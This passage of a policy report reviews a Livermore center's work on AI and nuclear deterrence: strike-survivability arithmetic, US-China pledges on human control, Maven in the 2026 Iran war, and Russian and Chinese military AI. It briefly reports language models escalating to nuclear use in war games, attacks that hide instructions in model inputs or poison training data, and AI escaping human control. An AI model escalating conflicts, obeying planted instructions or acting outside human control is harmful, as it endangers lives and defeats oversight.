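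But sensors good enough to find China's conventional missile launchers would probably find its nuclear ones too, so the United States can't easily reassure its allies without alarming Beijing. Davis also acknowledged that Russia or China might use nuclear weapons to escape a humiliating conventional defeat. A conventional advantage may therefore make war less likely but more dangerous if it starts.

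### How sturdy is deterrence?

Despite these dangers, Davis concluded that the fundamental calculus of deterrence "remains sturdy". AI was improving many weapons without giving anyone a decisive advantage, and an attacker with slightly better odds of destroying almost all of an enemy's forces would still risk catastrophe. Neither Davis nor the workshop summary puts numbers on this, so the figures that follow are this report's own illustration.

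Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each. An attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.90, and missile defenses intercept half of the warheads that the surviving launchers fire. On average, ten launchers survive and five warheads arrive. If each launcher's outcome is independent of the others', the chance that at least one warhead arrives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

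Now suppose AI raises the probability of destroying each launcher to 0.98. On average, two launchers survive and one warhead arrives. The chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

This supports Davis as far as the attacker is concerned, because a president who faces a 63% chance of losing at least one city still has an excellent reason not to attack. To reduce that chance to 10%, the attacker would need about a 99.8% chance of destroying each launcher.

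The victim's expected retaliation has fallen by four-fifths, and there is a 37% chance that none of its warheads would arrive. It would need 500 launchers to get back to an average of five warheads arriving. Alternatively, it could launch on warning. If all 100 missiles got away before the attack landed and the defenses still stopped half, 50 warheads would arrive. Launching early now multiplies the expected retaliation by fifty, up from ten. Deterrence may therefore be as strong as Davis thought while both arms race stability and crisis stability get worse.

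The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, especially with AI. If the same software identifies every launcher, one flaw can affect the whole attack. A decoy that fools it in one valley will probably fool it in the next. Suppose the software works 96% of the time, letting the attack destroy every launcher, and otherwise fails, so that the attack destroys only half. The average probability of destroying a launcher is still 0.98, and the expected number of warheads that arrive is still one. But the chance that any arrive is now only about 4%, and if any do, about 25 will. With independent errors, the chance of ten or more arriving was less than one in ten million.

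A 96% chance of complete success might tempt a reckless leader, but nobody could establish that figure without fighting the war, and the enemy would be trying to make the software fail. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may make counterforce strikes less reliable by improving deception and becoming a "fog of war machine".

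Even 0.90 may be too favorable to the attacker. Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to track launchers across a large country simultaneously, pass their positions to the weapons and hit them before they moved. Submarines would be even harder to track, because underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. Better software alone won't solve these problems, because they come partly from the limits of batteries and physics.

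### How the predictions have held up

The workshop summary called it highly unlikely that leaders would knowingly let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. So far that seems right. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control, and communications systems.

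The summits of 2026 extended the principle, at least in words. After the September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In remarks quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, Bessent ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions", which could leave many strikes uncovered. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no mention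 of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

These promises are weak evidence of restraint because countries gave up so little by making them. Ford describes the 2024 agreement as "low-hanging fruit" and notes one likely exception to the general reluctance, the Soviet Perimeter system. Ford says it would launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes and it lost contact with the General Staff. Horowitz is more cautious because accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

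The word "knowingly" also leaves a large gap, because AI could influence what leaders believe without their realizing it. Shanahan, a general whom Davis had quoted on the promise of military AI, worries that AI in intelligence and conventional weapons systems will do this. A president with sole authority over a launch could still act on an algorithm's mistake.

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, partly tested Davis's warnings about speed and bad data. When Davis wrote, Project Maven was a Pentagon program whose first task had been to help find Islamic State fighters. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and the total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Ford cites a report that an operator could approve as many as 80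 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

One of the first day's strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports blame outdated intelligence and overreliance on AI, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. But David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

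If the press reports are right, the strike closely resembles what Davis feared. But people using old intelligence have also bombed the wrong building without AI, as in Belgrade. AI may have contributed mostly by encouraging people to check less, but that will be hard to establish until the Pentagon publishes its review. US Central Command evidently thinks AI can also help prevent such mistakes. It has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

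The war is a poor test of nuclear escalation, since Iran has no nuclear weapons. But it does support a warning from the workshop that a surprise attack will probably raise the stakes if it isn't immediately decisive. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

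Davis's assessment was weakest on general AI, meaning systems that could reproduce human reasoning across many subjects. In 2019, Davis reported that most experts thought such systems were a long way off, which was a fair account of their views. In a 2017 survey cited by Horowitz, AI researchers expected on average that it would be about 45 years before an algorithm could do mathematical research by itself, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. Within ten years of the survey, new mathematics was coming from large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that can write, reason and operate software.

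Most of the dangers Davis described don't depend on that forecast. But a general system can both find targets for a government and advise it. Shanahan warns that officials may use language models for assessments that seem unrelated to nuclear weapons, and that the results may later end up in nuclear planning.

### Where other scholars put the danger

Davis is mainly concerned with whether nuclear forces would survive an attack, while Lonergan places more weight on reassurance. Deterrence requires a believable threat, but the enemy must also believe it can avoid punishment by holding back. Fast, autonomous weapons could strengthen the threat but weaken the reassurance, because people might not be able to stop them in time. Lonergan therefore doubts that AI will affect deterrence uniformly. This view fits the mix of dangers and benefits in Davis's paper better than a general conclusion that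 deterrence is sturdy would.

The Pentagon's priorities suggest conventional operations are the more immediate concern. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it is still working on AI to protect nuclear command networks. This broadly fits Davis's emphasis on ISR and Ford's on conventional targeting. Scharre and Depp also regard the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi as a valuable first step.

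Horowitz argues that countries confident in their second-strike capability have little reason to trust unreliable algorithms with nuclear tasks. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted, and autocrats who distrust their own officers might welcome a system that needs fewer of them. If so, a vulnerable rival has more reason to automate its response as the United States gets better at finding its missiles. Horowitz favors an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but warns that countries less sure they could retaliate may be less willing to sign it.

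## What has the center said about AI since large language models appeared?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the program that introduced most people to large language models, in November 2022. In January 2024, the center held a workshop on AI, and its staff then helped write a paper on Russian and Chinese military technology. Both describe AI as gradually changing the nuclear balance, mostly by improving existing weapons and sensors. The center has since published little specifically about AI and nuclear weapons, while researchers at Los Alamos have argued that AI is advancing too fast for current defense plans.

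### The 2024 workshop

More than 50 people from the United States and allied countries, including officials, military officers and academics, attended the workshop in January 2024. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) summarizes what they said.

A question at the 2018 workshop, according to Loss, was whether the United States would need to rethink nuclear deterrence by the end of the next decade. In 2024, only one of seven panels was about nuclear stability. The others covered the direction of the technology, Russia and China, small states and armed groups, American allies, competition, and governance. The discussion of AI had also shifted from mostly software that finds patterns in sensor data to general models that might transform scientific research.

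Participants thought Russia and China posed different problems. Russia wanted AI to improve what its forces already did, and had seen little success in Ukraine with uncrewed vehicles or AI-assisted command. But it could copy American or Chinese advances at much lower cost. China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was spending heavily in every area of the field. Its military expected the side that processed information faster to win, which made AI especially attractive. Its weaknesses included a shortage of skilled people and censorship rules that made companies restrict what their models could write.

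Nobody at the workshop had a good way to tell who was ahead. Spending, patents, published papers and doctorates can mislead because they don't measure quality and the Chinese Communist Party has reasons to inflate them. Participants suggested learning from how businesses judge their competitors. Some participants in 2018 had already blamed this kind of uncertainty for an AI arms race.

Participants cited biosecurity more often than any other worry. They thought biology was already fairly easy to misuse and that AI seemed to make it easier. The governance panel argued that a language model might give someone instructions for a biological or chemical weapon, but anyone who followed them would probably commit crimes that the police could notice. Panelists therefore wanted to enforce existing laws as well as write new ones. Enforcement seems more promising against chemical weapons than against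 a contagious pathogen, which could spread before anyone noticed the crime.

Buchanan and colleagues also describe a debate among governments and technologists about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can easily disable their safeguards. Some warn that hostile governments or groups may abuse such models. Others reply that people with bad intentions will find a capable model anyway, and that a ban could hinder innovation and work on countermeasures.

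The nuclear panel concluded that AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) posed little risk to stability, noting that nobody was using it to launch weapons autonomously. Panelists considered early warning, sensor data and maintenance low-risk uses. They underestimated the risk in early warning, where an error could convince a president that an attack was under way.

They were more concerned about whether AI would help an attacker find nuclear forces. AI could also help the defender hide them, for instance with an underwater decoy that sounds like a submarine. Buchanan and colleagues write that one "plausible future" is an arms race between decoys and ways of detecting them. Suppose an attacker has 200 warheads, each certain to destroy its target, and the defender has 100 launchers. Without decoys, no launcher survives. If the defender adds 300 perfect decoys, the attacker can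 hit only half of the 400 targets, and about 50 launchers survive. If the attacker's software then learns to recognize nine decoys in ten, 130 targets remain and the attacker can hit them all. Neither side could be sure before a war how well its software would work, so both would have reason to keep building.

### A forecast that failed

The workshop's participants expected several flaws to keep the US government from using language models in national security missions. The models make things up (known as hallucination), and attackers can hide instructions in the text a model reads or corrupt its training data.

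The forecast that the government would not use language models like Claude in national security work at all was wrong. Maven, the targeting system that American forces used against Iran in early 2026, was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time, according to The Next Web (2026) in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*. Claude's contribution to any particular strike is unclear.

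It was more accurate about the pace. In November 2025, Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the United States still had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defense needs. But they mainly blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement, not hallucinations. The participants had identified real flaws but overestimated how much those flaws would deter the government.

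Some of the other forecasts were more accurate. Panelists correctly expected a few countries and companies to keep control of the most advanced models. They also noticed that China was growing more supportive of open-source models as a way around American export controls. By late 2026, the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, though they were some months behind the leading American ones.

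### Russian and Chinese AI

*Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, by Krause, Peh and Warren, contains the center's most detailed analysis of AI since 2022. All three worked at the center, and Krause and Warren also belonged to a University of California institute. The paper was cleared for release in 2025, but its latest sources date from about the middle of 2024. Its file name refers to US Strategic Command, which is slight evidence that it was written for the command, but Krause, Peh and Warren do not say who asked for it or whether anyone used it.

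Krause and colleagues reviewed public writing on hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and AI. They complain that many studies start from what a weapon can do, such as fly faster, and assume that it must change strategy. Instead they ask three questions about each technology:

- Does it give a country an advantage or disadvantage, real or imagined?
- Does it make countries less certain about each other?
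- Does it affect how they communicate?

Hypersonic weapons show why this is useful. They are fast and can maneuver, but Russia and China can already get enough ordinary missiles past American defenses to retaliate. The new weapons therefore change little in an all-out nuclear war, although they could threaten American ships and bases in a regional one. The authors find Russia far behind in quantum technology and are more impressed by China, which has a satellite for exchanging encryption keys.

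They judge that Russia is also behind in AI, and that its military sees it as a way to do familiar things better. Electronic warfare may be an exception. A system called Bylina probably picks out enemy communications, decides how best to jam them and assigns a jamming station. Better versions could threaten American NC3. But if AI improved Russia's early warning and air defenses, its leaders might worry less about losing their second-strike capability, and deterrence could become more stable.

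China's military spends at least $1.6 billion a year on AI research and development, by one estimate cited in the paper. It wants AI to find targets, guide uncrewed vehicles and help commanders decide faster. But it lacks good training data and reliable ways to test its AI systems, and some senior officers don't trust the systems. Many Chinese experts worry that American AI could make China's nuclear forces easier to destroy.

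The paper reaches no conclusion on how Beijing will react to being behind. Beijing might become more cautious because it doubts its own systems, or more reckless because it fears losing its deterrent. The paper identifies a particular danger in using AI to decide whether to launch missiles during an attack, because leaders would have less time to talk to the other side or correct a mistake.

Language models appear only briefly. Krause and colleagues cite a study in which models playing war games consistently escalated, sometimes to nuclear use. The models may have done so because they learned from scholarship that covers escalation much more than de-escalation. Krause and colleagues doubt that future training data will be very different.

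The three questions are a sensible checklist, but they don't help a planner decide how much weight to give each answer. For example, better Russian early warning might make leaders feel safer but also make them more confident in a false alarm. Some of the evidence is also weak. To show that Russia lags, the authors cite patent rankings from 2019 that put it twelfth, although the 2024 workshop summary, which Peh helped write, had warned that patents were a potentially misleading measure. The authors also cite Russia's limited use of AI in Ukraine, which is better evidence.

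### The center's work in 2025 and 2026

Kimberly Peh continued to work on technology and edited the essay collection *In Search of Strategic Advantage* (2025) with Albertson. In one essay, Davis defines strategic advantage as using a technology's latent potential to gain power over rivals. In another, Caroline Wesson describes how China tries to innovate around American controls on advanced chips.

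Brandon Kirk Williams, a senior fellow, helped prepare the 2024 workshop summary. Williams is not the similarly named head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Williams's profile at Stanford's CISAC describes research on AI and quantum technology, contributions to NNSA reports on emerging technology, and time on loan to a Pentagon office concerned with new capabilities. The publications it describes are about cybersecurity and quantum competition, and it lists no AI paper from 2025 or 2026.

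AI was a minor topic in the center's recent workshops on deterrence. The reading list by Arroyo and colleagues for December 2025 includes a report on cyberattacks by Caleb Withers, who argues that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, but that this could change, partly because attackers can better tolerate unreliable software. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Potter, Buchanan and Wesson, 2026) contains the readings for a February 2026 workshop on how to fight and end such wars. *Deterrence Adaptation and the Strategy of Denial* (Albertson, 2026) describes a dialogue on regional wars and the defense of allies that began on June 30. None of the key questions for either meeting was about AI.

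AI's absence is most surprising in the materials for the May 2026 workshop on nuclear diplomacy between the United States, Russia and China. Peczeli and colleagues assigned nearly fifty readings for nine panels, including one on reducing risks, but their summaries never mention AI by name. They refer only to "emerging technologies", as in Li Bin's remark about accidental nuclear conflict. Participants may still have discussed AI, since a reading list doesn't record what people said. But the United States and China had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear launches. This was one of the few nuclear subjects on which they had agreed at all, so it would have been an obvious place to start.

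The center paid more attention to AI in biology. In *Biosecurity 2026*, prepared for a March 2026 workshop, Graham, Keay and colleagues (2026) chose readings with differing views on how much AI has changed the danger of biological weapons. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that AI may remove some obstacles for weapons makers, but that testing and delivering a weapon remain the main difficulties. Tal Feldman and Jonathan Feldman are more worried, because companies check orders for genetic material against known pathogens, while AI can design new proteins. Both arguments could be right, because designing a dangerous protein is only one step toward making a usable weapon.

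In one of the readings, Al Mauroni and Cross argue that China's nuclear arsenal makes it harder for the United States to threaten retaliation for a biological attack. If AI helped China develop a biological weapon with limited effects, Beijing might expect to use it in a regional war without provoking a major response. They acknowledge that public sources do not prove China has an active biological weapons program.

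### AI at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which hosts the center, uses AI much more than the center writes about it. *AI at LLNL* lists nuclear deterrence, modernization of the warhead stockpile, fusion and materials among the laboratory's uses of AI. Livermore's researchers combine AI with experimental data and physics-based simulations. This matters for weapons work because the United States no longer tests warheads by exploding them, so designers need other ways to check their predictions.

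Fusion experiments provide some of that evidence. At Livermore, 192 lasers heat a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel to recreate some of the extreme conditions of a nuclear explosion. The Defense Post's *California Nuclear Lab Automates Research With AI and Supercomputing* describes a system that helps design the pellets using AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The system runs on two supercomputers, El Capitan and Tuolumne.

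Livermore has also worked with the drug company AstraZeneca on antibodies. According to Graham and colleagues, the researchers used AI and supercomputers to examine more than 10 billion possible changes to an antibody. The version they chose was 100 times more potent against virus variants that emerged during the study.

More such work is likely. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department, which owns the laboratory, to build a computing platform for AI-assisted science. The University of California has its own program to connect its campuses with the national laboratories, and Livermore sent representatives to the program's summit, according to IGCC's *UC AI Science at Scale Summit Showcases Landmark Innovations*.

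The center's papers show little sign of any of this. The March 2026 reading list covers the antibody project, but only through a news article that anyone could have cited. Krause and colleagues rely on public sources and do not draw on the laboratory's experience with AI. The center's analysts may well learn from colleagues in private. A paper on how much AI speeds up warhead design, or how often it misleads the designers, would make better use of the center's location than another survey of published work.

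### A sharper warning from Los Alamos

Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos, expect AI to upset defense planning much more quickly. They describe weapons development and scientific progress as two clocks, which planners have assumed would stay roughly in step. The first of the new Columbia-class missile submarines should take eleven years to build, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up science, an adversary could find a way to defeat the submarines long before the United States could replace them.

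Generous and colleagues support this with examples of what AI had done by about 2023. One AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. At the old rate, with computing speed doubling every 18 months, that improvement would have taken about 23 years. Another AI system identified nearly 400,000 stable new materials, which would have taken researchers 160 years at their previous rate of about 2,500 a year.

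These figures exaggerate how quickly weapons might change. Engineers still have to build a missile however fast a weather model runs, and they still have to make a new material and find a use for it. The economic argument is stronger. A team of six mathematicians might spend about a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents, an AI attempt would be worth making even with only about one three-millionth of the team's chance of success. This works only when checking an answer costs little, which is true of codebreaking but much less true of, say, a new kind of submarine detector that someone must build and try at sea.

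They also doubt that deterrence will always work. An attacker might use AI to hide who was responsible for a cyberattack or an epidemic. A country might bomb a rival's data centers because it feared falling a few months behind. Threats of retaliation might not deter an AI system outside human control. Buchanan and colleagues report no discussion of that last possibility at the 2024 workshop.

The disagreement with the center is partly about method. Krause and colleagues study programs that Russia and China have written about, so their claims are easier to check, but this approach is poorly suited to anticipating a sudden discovery. The Los Alamos authors are trying to prepare for discoveries not yet made, so they cannot say which weapon would fail or when. In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority.

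Generous and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the existing nuclear modernization program is not enough, a view also expressed at the center's 2025 symposium. The main reason given at the symposium was China's larger arsenal, which would call for more or different nuclear weapons. If the main problem is instead fast and unpredictable science, buying more of the same weapons could leave the United States with a larger force that has the same weakness. Generous and colleagues would prefer a variety of weapons that an enemy could not defeat in the same way, though they admit that this could start a destabilizing arms race.

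They also want the national laboratories to have an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where many AI agents would look for new weapons and for flaws in existing ones. Los Alamos's AI office helped pay for the paper, and the laboratory would probably benefit if the government accepted the proposal. But a small version would be a reasonable test of their argument. If the agents found serious weaknesses in systems that experts had already examined, the center's view that change will be gradual would be hard to defend.
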